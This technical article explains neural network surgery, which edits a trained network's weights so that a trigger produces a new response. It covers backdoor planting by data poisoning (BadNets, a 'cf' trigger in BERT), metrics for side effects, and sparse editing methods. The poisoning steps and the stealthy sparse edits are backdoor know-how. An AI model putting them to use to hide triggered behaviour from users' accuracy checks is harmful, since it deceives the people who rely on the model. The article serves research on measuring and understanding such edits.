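# Neural network surgery: editing a trained network's weights to add a behaviour with few side effects

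## Trained networks, triggers and the usual way to add a behaviour

Neural network surgery means changing the weights of a trained neural network so that it responds in a new way to chosen inputs and in the old way to all others. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) gave the term this meaning in *Neural Network Surgery*. They worked on text classifiers, an image classifier and dialogue systems, and added behaviours ranging from a planted misclassification to a scripted reply to a line from Star Wars.

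A little more training is usually enough to add the new response. Keeping the network's other responses unchanged is much harder, because every input passes through the same weights and a change made for one input can alter the answer to another.

### A network and its weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and its output is another list, such as one probability for each possible label. The adjustable numbers are its parameters, or weights, and they determine which output follows from which input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the function as F_Θ, where Θ stands for all the parameters together. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights w, adds a further set of parameters b (the biases),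 and passes each result through a simple non-linear function φ:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The network's design (the number of layers, their width and the choice of φ) stays fixed while the parameters Θ vary. Two networks of the same design can behave quite differently solely because their parameters differ.

The smallest useful case has a single unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative from six features of the text. For one short, mixed review the calculation runs like this:

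| Feature | Value in the review | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 |

The products and the bias add up to 0.83, a raw score called the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the logit to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels the review positive. A classifier with more than two labels has one logit for each label.

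### Training, pre-training and fine-tuning

In practice, an algorithm finds the weights from examples with known labels, using a loss function to measure error. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the correct label is positive, and −log 0.30, or 1.2, if it is negative. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the examples.

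At each step of the search, the algorithm computes the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew, and then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. For the review classifier, the gradient is (ŷ − y)xⱼ, where ŷ is the predicted probability, y is the correct answer (1 or 0) and xⱼ is the value of the feature that the weight multiplies. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a positive review with two features, the number of positive words (three) and the number of negative words (two). All parameters start at zero, so the prediction is 0.5 and the error ŷ − y is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on positive words moves to 0.15, the weight on negative words to 0.1 and the bias to 0.05.

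The weight for negative words went up, even though such words should count against a review, because this positive review happened to contain two of them. The weight will fall below zero only after training on negative reviews full of negative words. A training step changes every weight whose feature is present in the example, whether or not that feature is the reason for the label.

Larger networks stack many such units and have many more parameters. The text classifier that Zhang and colleagues edited, a version of the language model BERT, has 110 million. The loss of the single-unit classifier has at most one minimum, so training leads to the same weights from any starting point. The loss of a multi-layer network may have more than one minimum, and further training can leave the network with quite different weights and about the same average loss.

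Few people train a large network from scratch. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, and fine-tuning as the further training that adapts the model to a particular task. The distinction matters less for surgery, which can start from either kind of model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, began their text experiments with a BERT model already fine-tuned for sentiment classification. From here on, "pre-trained model" means any trained network that somebody wants to adapt.

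### Triggers, backdoors and patches

A trigger is a pattern in an input that activates the added behaviour. It may be a patch of pixels or a rare word, such as the letters "cf", which Zhang and colleagues inserted at a random position in a sentence. A clean input is one without the trigger.

A behaviour added in secret and with harmful intent is a backdoor. The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues, who built a road-sign detector that labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, as NIST notes in its glossary, because otherwise the behaviour would appear by chance and reveal the attack.

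Gu and colleagues stated the attacker's aims formally. A user outsources training, receives a set of parameters, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold. The attacker therefore needs parameters that reach the threshold on the user's clean examples and give every input with the trigger the label the attacker has chosen, which differs from the label an honestly trained model would give. Neither condition constrains the output for any individual clean input, so a tampered model can correct a hundred of the honestly trained model's test errors, make a hundred new ones, and still have the same accuracy.

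The same technique has harmless uses. A company may want its dialogue system to stop producing insults, or to return a seasonal greeting for two weeks in winter. Zhang and colleagues call this benign use patching, and a behaviour added this way is a patch. A patch and a backdoor can be the same edit to the weights, but they differ in who makes the edit, why, and whether the users know.

### Poisoning-based tuning

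One might build a backdoor from two networks side by side, one for the ordinary task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that switches between them. Gu and colleagues rule this out because the user normally specifies the design of the network and would notice the extra parts. The trigger detector has to fit inside the existing design, through the choice of weights alone. To find such weights they poisoned the training data, and their procedure became the standard one:

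1. Choose a trigger and a target response. For a classifier of handwritten digits the trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images.
2. Pick a random fraction of the training examples, make copies and put the trigger on each copy.
3. Give the copies the target label in place of the true one, so that a 7 with the bright pixel carries the label 8, for instance.
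4. Add the copies to the original training set and train all the parameters on the mixture.

Step 4 uses the same algorithm and loss as training without an attack, though Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the step size or the number of examples per step to get the error to settle.

It worked very well. Their unmodified digit classifier had an accuracy of 99.5%. They tried all 90 ways of making it label one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly, and the network failed to give the planted label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, where the trigger raises every label by one, the average clean error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the unmodified network, and more than 99% of triggered images got the planted label. A larger share of triggered copies in the training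 data made the backdoor more reliable but increased the clean error, and a share of 10% was already enough for the backdoor to work.

The road-sign detector gave similar averages, but accuracy changed unevenly across types of sign. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, a loss that a user might attribute to chance. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell much further, from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs, but the drop would matter to a driver who depends on the detector to read speed-limit signs.

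Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the network. In the digit classifiers, some filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns) had become dedicated trigger detectors. In the sign detector, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer active only when the trigger was present. They then retrained the detector's final layers on Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. When they multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, even though the neurons had seemed to respond only to the trigger. This was a direct edit to a few chosen weights, made years before anybody called it surgery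 in the present sense.

Zhang and colleagues took poisoning-based tuning as the baseline for their own methods. They start from the trained weights and look for the parameters that minimise the loss on the modified data:

w* = arg min L(w)

For a patch, the "poisoned" examples are the ones that show the desired new reply. This objective has no term for the old weights or the old answers, so only the clean examples in the mixture protect the old behaviour, by training the model towards the correct labels on average.

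Training the review classifier to respond to a trigger also changes its other weights, as a small calculation shows. We add a seventh feature, the presence of "cf", with a weight of zero. An invented hostile review has one positive word, three negative words, no pronouns, no "no", no exclamation mark and a log-length of 4, which gives it a logit of −9.6. We then insert "cf", relabel the review as positive and take one training step of size 0.1. The error is almost exactly −1, so the weight on "cf" rises by 0.1, but the weight on positive words also rises by 0.1, the weight on negative words by 0.3, the weight on length by 0.4 and the bias by 0.1. The logit of the triggered review rises by 2.8 to −6.8, so the review is still classified as negative. The "cf" feature accounts for only 0.1 of that rise.

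The step also changed the classifier's answer on a clean review that doesn't contain "cf". When one positive word in the mixed review from the table is replaced with a neutral one, the review's probability of being positive is 0.16 before the step and 0.71 after it. Clean examples later in the training will push the shared weights back, but they push towards low average loss, so the classifier may not return to its earlier answer on this review. Raising only the weight on "cf", to 20, would have added the behaviour to the hostile review without changing the score of any clean review, but real networks seldom have a weight that affects only inputs containing the trigger.

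### What surgery adds

Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical dialogue system. Its owners want it to answer "happy new year" when a user says "happy new year", so they tune it on examples of that exchange. The tuned system gives the right reply, and its accuracy on ordinary conversation is unchanged. But it may also have started to answer "happy new year" to anyone who uses the word "happy" or "new", including a user who writes "I am happy". This is the same fault as in the review classifier. The phrase shares its words with many other sentences, and training changes the responses to all of them together. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of change, in the response to one particular input, an instance-wise side effect, and they propose measuring such changes separately from accuracy.

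They therefore define surgery as a tuning process that changes only a small fraction of a pre-trained network's parameters and introduces minimal instance-wise side effects. They intend it for situations where the new task overlaps heavily with the old one, so the network needs a correction rather than general retraining. Users care about having few side effects, and changing few parameters is the proposed way to achieve that. Whether it does so reliably is an empirical question, and there are other ways to pursue the same goal, such as allowing every weight to change but only by a little.

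"Surgery" has at least two other meanings in machine learning. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, use it for transferring trained weights to a network of a different design. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, went through 20 major changes to its inputs and architecture in ten months of continuous training. At each change, its developers worked out which weights they could keep and which they had to start afresh. They estimated that retraining from scratch every time would have taken about 40 months. The new network is meant to start with the same behaviour as the old one, so there is no trigger and no added response. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, change a model's behaviour in general. They train a simple classifier to find the direction in a language model's internal activity that separates, say, toxic from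 non-toxic text, then add a multiple of that direction to selected rows of weights, about 67 million parameters in a model of 7 billion. On one set of prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, the toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 5.17. Such an edit is meant to affect the model's general manner, whereas surgery in the sense of Zhang and colleagues succeeds only if ordinary inputs get the same answers as before.

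## What counts as a side effect and how it is measured

The measured effect of an edit on a network's answers to clean inputs depends on whether one compares averages or individual answers. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) calls the first comparison global consistency and the second instance-wise consistency.

The two usual global measures are clean accuracy and clean loss, which is the average cross-entropy on clean inputs. The loss also depends on the network's confidence. If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.99 to 0.60 on every input, accuracy in a two-class task stays at 100% while the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51.

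Accuracy alone only loosely limits how many answers an edit could have changed. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.87% of inputs before an edit and on 92.72% after it. The share of inputs that changed between right and wrong could be anywhere from 1.15%, if the edited model still makes every old error, to 13.4%, if the two models have no errors in common.

### The consistency score

Zhang and colleagues proposed the consistency score to find out where in such a range an edit lies. It is the Pearson correlation, over n clean inputs, between the model's scores before and after the edit:

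C = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(s′ᵢ − s̄′) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(s′ᵢ − s̄′)²]

Here sᵢ is the score of the original model's answer to input i, s′ᵢ is the score of the edited model's answer, and s̄ and s̄′ are their averages. For a classifier, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a dialogue system, the score is BLEU, which measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with that of a reference reply. C is a correlation rather than a distance because different tasks have metrics on different scales, whereas a correlation always lies between −1 and 1.

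For example, suppose the model gets eight of ten inputs right before the edit and eight right after it, so both averages are 0.8. A right answer deviates from the average by 0.2 and a wrong one by −0.8, so each sum of squares in the denominator is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. Only the numerator depends on which inputs the model gets wrong.

| Wrong before | Wrong after | Numerator | C | Inputs that changed |
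|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 9 and 10 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 8 and 9 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 7 and 8 | −0.4 | −0.25 | 4 |

In the second row, seven inputs are right both times (7 × 0.04), one is wrong both times (0.64) and two have changed (2 × −0.16), which adds up to 0.6. Accuracy is 80% in every row.

### From scores to changed answers

A correlation of 0.572 means little to somebody deciding whether to install an edited model. With right-or-wrong scores, however, it converts into a number of changed answers. Let A be the accuracy before the edit, A′ the accuracy after it, and R the share of inputs that the model gets right both times. The formula for C then reduces to

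C = (R − AA′) / √[A(1 − A)A′(1 − A′)]

and therefore

R = AA′ + C√[A(1 − A)A′(1 − A′)]

A is the model's accuracy before the edit, A′ is its accuracy after the edit, and R is the share of inputs it gets right both times. The share of inputs that went from right to wrong is A − R, and the share that went from wrong to right is A′ − R. Their sum, A + A′ − 2R, is the share of inputs on which the edit changed whether the model was right.

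Zhang and colleagues published the numbers needed for this calculation in their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The original classifier had an accuracy of 93.87%. After poisoning-based tuning, accuracy was 92.72% and consistency was 0.572. The square root in the formula is 0.0623, so R, the share of images classified correctly both before and after tuning, is 0.8704 + 0.572 × 0.0623 = 0.9060. The share of images whose classification changed between right and wrong is then 0.9387 + 0.9272 − 2 × 0.9060 = 0.0539. For their best surgery method, which altered 500 of 11 million parameters, that share is 0.0206.

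| CIFAR-10 test images | Poisoning-based tuning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after the edit | 92.72% | 94.01% |
| Consistency score | 0.572 | 0.819 |
| Right both times | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Wrong, then right | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| **Changed between right and wrong** | **5.4%** | **2.1%** |
| Wrong both times | 4.0% | 5.0% |

On a test set of 10,000 images, poisoning-based tuning had a net loss of 115 correct answers but changed about 540 answers. Surgery had a net gain of 14 and changed about 210. These counts are approximate because the published figures are averages of three runs, and applying a nonlinear formula to averages does not give the exact average number of changes.

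Two models with these accuracies would differ on 12.5% of the images if their errors were unrelated. Separately trained networks usually differ on fewer because they share some errors. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier from random weights and compared it with a clean one of nearly equal accuracy (94.74% against 94.72%). The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.547, which means they differed on about 4.5% of images. The model tuned in the surgery experiments was therefore no closer to its starting point than a separately trained model might be, although this comparison is rough because the networks and set-ups were different. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tuned their own clean model on the full training data, the correlation was 0.739, or a difference on about 2.6% of images.

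### Cases in which the score misleads

A consistency score needs a global measure beside it, because a correlation does not change when one set of values is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. If an edit halved the BLEU score of every reply a dialogue system gives, the consistency score would still be exactly 1, but the average BLEU score would show the damage.

BLEU can also miss side effects, because two very different replies can have the same overlap with the reference, often close to none. If a system used to reply to "I am happy" with something irrelevant and now replies "happy new year", both replies may score near zero, and C then doesn't reflect the side effect that motivated the idea.

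Similarly, if a classifier labelled a photograph of a ship "truck" before the edit and "airplane" after it, the photograph scores 0 both times. According to the last row of the table, up to 4.0% of images could have moved from one wrong class to another after poisoning-based tuning, and up to 5.0% after surgery. The 5.4% and 2.1% are therefore lower bounds on the share of images whose label changed. Moves between wrong classes matter in a backdoored model if the new label is the attacker's class.

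C is undefined when the model answers every input correctly before or after the edit, because the per-input scores then don't vary and the denominator is zero. When the model makes very few errors, small changes can move C a lot. With two errors in 10,000 inputs before the edit and two after it, C is 1 if both errors are the same, about 0.5 if one is, and about 0 if neither is, even though at most four answers have changed. For a digit classifier with 99.5% accuracy, a plain count of changed answers is safer.

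The share of inputs that change depends on accuracy as well as on C. If accuracy is A both before and after the edit, the share is 2A(1 − A)(1 − C), so a C of 0.8 means that 2.3% of inputs change at 94% accuracy and 7.5% at 75%. A task with a higher C can therefore have more changed inputs. In one set of experiments by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, poisoning-based tuning had a C of 0.697 on CIFAR-10 and 0.775 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. The formula gives about 3.4% changed images on CIFAR-10 and 8.0% on CIFAR-100.

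A loss of accuracy also lowers the highest score an edit can reach. Poisoning-based tuning in the table could have scored at most 0.91, even if it had corrected none of the original errors and only introduced new ones. Part of the gap between its score of 0.572 and 1 therefore reflects the fall in accuracy, which readers can already see in the accuracy column.

### Distances between outputs

Right-or-wrong scores ignore every change in the model's confidence. Other measures compare the full output for each clean input and then average over the inputs, and they need no correct labels. Write zₖ and z′ₖ for the logit of class k before and after the edit, and pₖ and qₖ for its probability. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues used four such measures beside the Pearson correlation:

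- squared logit distance, Σ(z′ₖ − zₖ)²
- squared probability distance, Σ(qₖ − pₖ)²
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)
- a symmetrised divergence that they label JS, for Jensen–Shannon

The label "Jensen–Shannon divergence" is misleading here. Standard Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the mixture (p + q)/2, and it cannot exceed log 2, which is 0.69 with natural logarithms. The formula in the paper has no mixture. As printed, it averages KL(p‖q) with itself, which would equal KL(p‖q), but the reported JS values differ from the KL values and run as high as 1.598. They are most likely averages of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), which have no upper limit. The reported values are not comparable with standard Jensen–Shannon values from other work.

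An invented two-class example shows how these measures relate to the model's decision. In the first case, the probabilities go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, so the label stays the same. In the second, they go from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52, so the label changes. The logit distance is calculated with the second class's logit fixed at zero in both cases.

| Measure | 0.90 → 0.60, same label | 0.52 → 0.48, new label |
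|---|---|---|
| Squared logit distance | 3.2 | 0.026 |
| Squared probability distance | 0.18 | 0.0032 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.23 | 0.0032 |
| Average of KL in both directions | 0.27 | 0.0032 |
| Standard Jensen–Shannon | 0.063 | 0.0008 |
| Total variation, ½Σ\|pₖ − qₖ\| | 0.30 | 0.04 |

All six distances are larger in the case where the user would notice nothing. That is fine if the aim is to detect any drift, but it means that a distance cannot replace a count of changed answers on particular inputs.

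Each distance can also mislead. Adding 1 to all ten logits of a classifier gives a squared logit distance of 10 without changing any probability. Squared probability distance is small when a class's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, though that drop can matter if the class is a rare disease. KL divergence weights each class by its old probability, so it rises only slightly when a class with negligible old probability gains a little, and it becomes infinite if the new model gives zero probability to a class that had nonzero probability under the old model.

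The best evidence on whether a small average divergence implies few changed answers comes from research on compression, where the aim is also to change a model's weights without changing its behaviour. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, and proposes counting flips, the percentage of answers that go from correct to incorrect or back. The CIFAR-10 table shows this percentage in bold. The paper also reports that KL divergence correlates well with flips.

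Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined the relation more closely on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open language models. The flip rate is the share of positions in a text at which the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) changes, whether or not it was correct. It was nearly equal to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence predicted the flip rate less well. For small changes, the flip rate was roughly proportional to the square root of KL, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. An average KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that the most probable token had changed at anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of positions.

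The square root arises because a perturbation that shifts the logits by a small amount ε changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while KL grows only with ε². The factor varies mainly because KL is an average over tokens, and a few badly affected tokens can dominate it. Felicio's perturbations narrowed the gap between the leading tokens about as often as they widened it. An edit that plants a response pushes in a chosen direction, so the one-to-one relation with total variation may not hold for it. Felicio lists other studies of compressed models, from 2026, that report KL, total variation or standard Jensen–Shannon divergence.

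### Negative flips

A similar problem arises when companies replace a model with a newer version that is better on average but fails on some inputs the old one handled. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input that goes from right to wrong a negative flip and one that goes from wrong to right a positive flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. In the CIFAR-10 table, it is 3.3% for poisoning-based tuning and 1.0% for surgery.

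Negative flips arise even without an intended change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips are evenly divided. To compare tasks with different error rates, Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate that unrelated errors would produce, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. The resulting relative rate is 48% for poisoning-based tuning and 17% for surgery.

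Papers differ in the denominator they use for this rate. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs that the old model got right, rather than by all inputs. This makes little difference when the old model is 94% accurate, since a rate of 3.3% becomes 3.5%, but at 40% accuracy a rate of 4% becomes 10%. In one of their examples, a newer Qwen language model names the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where its predecessor gave the expected answer, the blue whale. They also tried to predict which inputs would flip from right to wrong, using the model's confidence and several divergences between the old and new outputs, and found no signal that worked best across tasks and updates.

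Negative flips are still used as a measure. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) applies it to image classifiers that learn additional classes, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to models that learn to decline a question. Leaving out positive flips makes sense in both cases because a corrected error is a benefit. Surgery is stricter because it aims to add one behaviour and change little else. An owner who wanted only a holiday greeting may welcome an accidental correction, but it is still an unplanned change and evidence that the edit affected inputs it was not meant to affect. Counting negative flips also requires correct labels and, like the consistency score, misses changes from one wrong class to another.

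### False alarms for the target class

A backdoor that sends triggered inputs to one class can easily send some clean inputs there too. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), where language models directly edit the weights of other networks, Wang, Lu and Li measure these errors separately with a false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs from other classes that the edited model assigns to the target class. A model that assigned every input to the target class would have an attack success rate and a false-positive rate of 100%.

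The false-positive rate captured most of the damage to one of their edited CIFAR-10 classifiers but little of the damage to another. The original classifier had an accuracy of 91.96% and a false-positive rate of 1.11%. One edit reduced accuracy to 69.47% and raised the false-positive rate to 24.41%. Applied to the 9,000 test images that aren't airplanes, that rate would account for roughly 2,200 of about 3,050 errors, so most of the damage consisted of images wrongly classified as airplanes. Another edit reduced accuracy to 83.54% but raised the false-positive rate to only 2.03%, which would account for roughly 180 of about 1,650 errors. Nearly all of its damage consisted of other misclassifications, so the false-positive rate alone would have made the edit look almost harmless.

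Wang, Lu and Li report clean accuracy, false-positive rate and the number of changed parameters, but no instance-wise measure. For one digit classifier, accuracy was 94.99% and the false-positive rate 0.61% both before and after an edit to six weights. The edit may have changed no clean answers, or it may have corrected some errors and introduced an equal number of new ones, changing the answers for up to 10% of the images. The true share is probably near zero, but confirming that would require counting the changed answers.

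### Locality in language models

Language models give answers of any length to an unlimited range of questions, which makes "the same answer as before" harder to define. Researchers who edit single facts, such as where a person works, test whether the answers to unrelated questions change, and call this measure locality or specificity. The terms are not used consistently. *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for the success of the edit itself and "locality" for the absence of side effects.

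The definitions also differ in what they compare the edited model's answers with. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) and *MetaKE* (2026) both report a measure called specificity on ZsRE, a data set of factual questions. The first compares the edited model's answers with the data set's reference answers, while the second compares them with the model's own top prediction before the edit. Of the two, only *MetaKE*'s measure is instance-wise in the sense used here, and it has the advantage of detecting a change from one wrong answer to another. *SCAN* (2026) also checks whether predictions stay unchanged, and adds a general test of knowledge and reasoning as a global measure.

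Comparing an edited model's answers with reference answers, instead of with its own answers before the edit, can give a low score to an edit that had no side effects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of the ZsRE locality questions to an unedited Llama-3 model. Its answers agreed in substance with the reference on only about 33% of them. Even on those, it used the exact reference wording 0.5% of the time, since a model may write "MIT" where the data set has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

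A more lenient version gives credit for each token separately. The tester gives the model the reference answer up to some point and checks whether its top choice for the next token is correct. The unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it could not. A model given "Massachusetts" can easily predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was, so much of this score reflects fluency, and it is a poor measure of whether a fact has survived.

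For data sets of invented facts, such as CounterFact, a common test compares the probabilities of the original and new answers. Suppose an edit changes one person's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model is then asked where a colleague at the Illinois institute works, and the edit passes if Illinois is still more probable than Massachusetts. *HiEdit* (2026) and other recent studies use metrics of this kind. The test detects whether the new fact has spread to related questions, but an edit that made "Stanford" the most probable answer would still pass if Illinois remained more probable than Massachusetts.

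Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit instead of using reference answers. The simplest version measures KL divergence at the last token of the question. They found that such measures responded more reliably than the older ones when they strengthened or weakened the part of an editing method that protects other knowledge. The KL comparison covers only the first token of the answer, so it avoids the fluency problem but can miss a reply that begins as before and goes wrong later.

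## Changing as few parameters as possible: the 2021 surgery methods

Poisoning-based tuning can change every weight in the network. Zhang and colleagues kept its training data and loss but limited the number of parameters the edit changes. This changed-parameter count is the L0 norm ‖w − w₀‖₀, where w₀ is the list of initial weights and w the list of edited ones.

It is hard to decide which weights to change. A network with 11 million parameters has about 2 × 10²⁰ possible sets of three, too many to test. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of shortcut. Lagrange methods penalize changes during training, selecting methods choose the weights before training starts, and dynamic methods start with all the weights as candidates and rule out most of them during training.

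### The Lagrange method

The most direct approach is to add the count to the loss:

w* = arg min [L(w) + λ‖w − w₀‖₀]

The constant λ is the price of changing one more weight. Gradient-based training can't use this formula because a weight that has moved by 0.001 adds as much to the count as a weight that has moved by 1, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes:

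w* = arg min [L(w) + λ‖w − w₀‖₁]

This penalty grows by λ for each unit of distance a weight moves from its initial value, even when the move is very small. A weight therefore stays at its initial value unless moving it lowers the loss by more than λ per unit. A squared penalty would add almost nothing for very small moves, so nearly every weight would end up slightly changed.

An ordinary training step seldom lands exactly on the initial value, though, and a weight that is off by a millionth still counts as changed. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by soft thresholding, a correction after every step. If the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) has moved the weights to w′, the correction is

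z = w′ − w₀

w = w₀ + sgn(z) · max(|z| − γ, 0)

where sgn(z) is the sign of the change and γ is the step size times λ. The correction shortens every change by γ and cancels any change smaller than γ. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.2, γ is 0.002. A weight that started at 0.500 and moved to 0.503 goes back to 0.501, while one that moved to 0.4985 goes back to exactly 0.500.

In the simplest form of gradient descent, a weight can leave its initial value only if its gradient is larger than λ. The BERT experiments instead used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so even weights with very small gradients take steps of nearly full length. This may be why the Lagrange method changed a few hundred weights in an image classifier trained with the simpler kind of optimiser, but tens of millions in BERT.

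The user of this method controls the number of changed weights only indirectly, through λ, and the number doesn't vary consistently with λ. In the image experiments, λ = 0.1 produced 303 changed weights, while λ = 0.2, which should have produced fewer, produced 488. Soft thresholding also shrinks the changes that the new behaviour needs at every step, whereas an L0 penalty would add the same penalty for each changed weight, however far it moved.

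### Selecting methods

A selecting method picks n weights, trains only those on the poisoned data and leaves all the others fixed, so the count can't exceed n. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways to pick them:

- **At random.**
- **By change.** Run ordinary poisoning-based tuning first, which gives a reference model with weights wᵣ. Then pick the n weights with the largest |wᵣ − w₀|.
- **By gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss on the modified training data at the initial weights and pick the n weights with the largest absolute values.
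- **By loss change allocation.** Estimate how much each weight contributed to the fall in loss between w₀ and wᵣ, and pick the n largest contributors.

In a well-trained model, the gradient on clean data is close to zero, so most of the initial gradient comes from the triggered examples. Selecting weights by gradient therefore finds the ones that initially most affect the loss on those examples, but it ignores how much each weight can usefully change. Selecting weights by how much they change, however, can pick ones that change a lot without affecting the loss.

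Loss change allocation combines the two quantities. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, devised it to find out which parameters do the work in ordinary training. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of gradient times movement, and each term in the sum is one weight's share. Adding up a weight's shares along a path gives its allocation:

LCAₖ = Σₜ gₖ(t) · [θₖ(t + 1) − θₖ(t)]

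Here θₖ(t) is the value of weight k at point t on the path, and gₖ(t) is the gradient of the loss for that weight. The shares of all the weights add up to the total change in loss. A negative share means the weight helped lower the loss, so Zhang and colleagues pick the n weights with the lowest shares.

Lan and colleagues followed the path that training took. For surgery, Zhang and colleagues used a straight line from w₀ to wᵣ, divided into two steps for BERT and three for the image classifier. The total change in loss is the same along any path between the two models, but each weight's share depends on the path, so the straight-line values don't show how the reference model learned. The steps are also long enough for the gradient to change a good deal within each one. Both papers correct for this by averaging the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of a step, weighted 1/6, 4/6 and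 1/6.

The rules can give different results, as in this invented example with three weights. From w₀ to wᵣ, the gradient of weight A stays at −0.1, while the gradients of B and C rise steadily from −4 and −6 to zero.

| Weight | Movement | Gradient at the start | Average gradient | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.05 | −4 | −2 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | −6 | −3 | −0.03 |

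With n = 1, selection by change would pick A, selection by gradient would pick C, and loss change allocation would pick B, which accounts for 0.10 of the total fall of 0.16. Using only the gradient at the start would give B a fall of 0.20, twice the correct value.

Experiments by Lan and colleagues give some reason to distrust how far a weight moves in training as a guide to its usefulness. Across several small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss at an average training step reduced it, and the rest increased it. However, these networks were being trained from random starting weights, and a smaller share of weights may move in unhelpful directions when one behaviour is added to a trained network.

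### The dynamic method

The dynamic method makes its choice while the edit is under way:

1. Allow all the weights to change, and give each one an indicator I that starts at zero.
2. Take a training step on the modified data, updating only the weights that may still change.
3. Replace each of these weights' indicators with αI + f. In one version f is the square of the weight's distance from its initial value, and in the other it is the square of the current gradient.
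4. At regular intervals, remove the weights with the lowest indicators from the set and reset them to their initial values.
5. When n weights remain, stop removing any and continue to train those.

The constant α is a little below 1, so recent steps count for more than old ones. With α = 0.97, the setting for BERT, a value from 30 steps ago counts 40% as much as a current one. A removed weight can't return to the set.

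In the dynamic method, the remaining weights keep training after each round of removals, so they can compensate for the removed ones. Selection by change or by loss change allocation doesn't include this further training. It takes its n weights from a reference model in which all the weights were trained together, and some of them may have been useful only in combination with others that are now back at their initial values. That may be why the dynamic method did better in the experiments.

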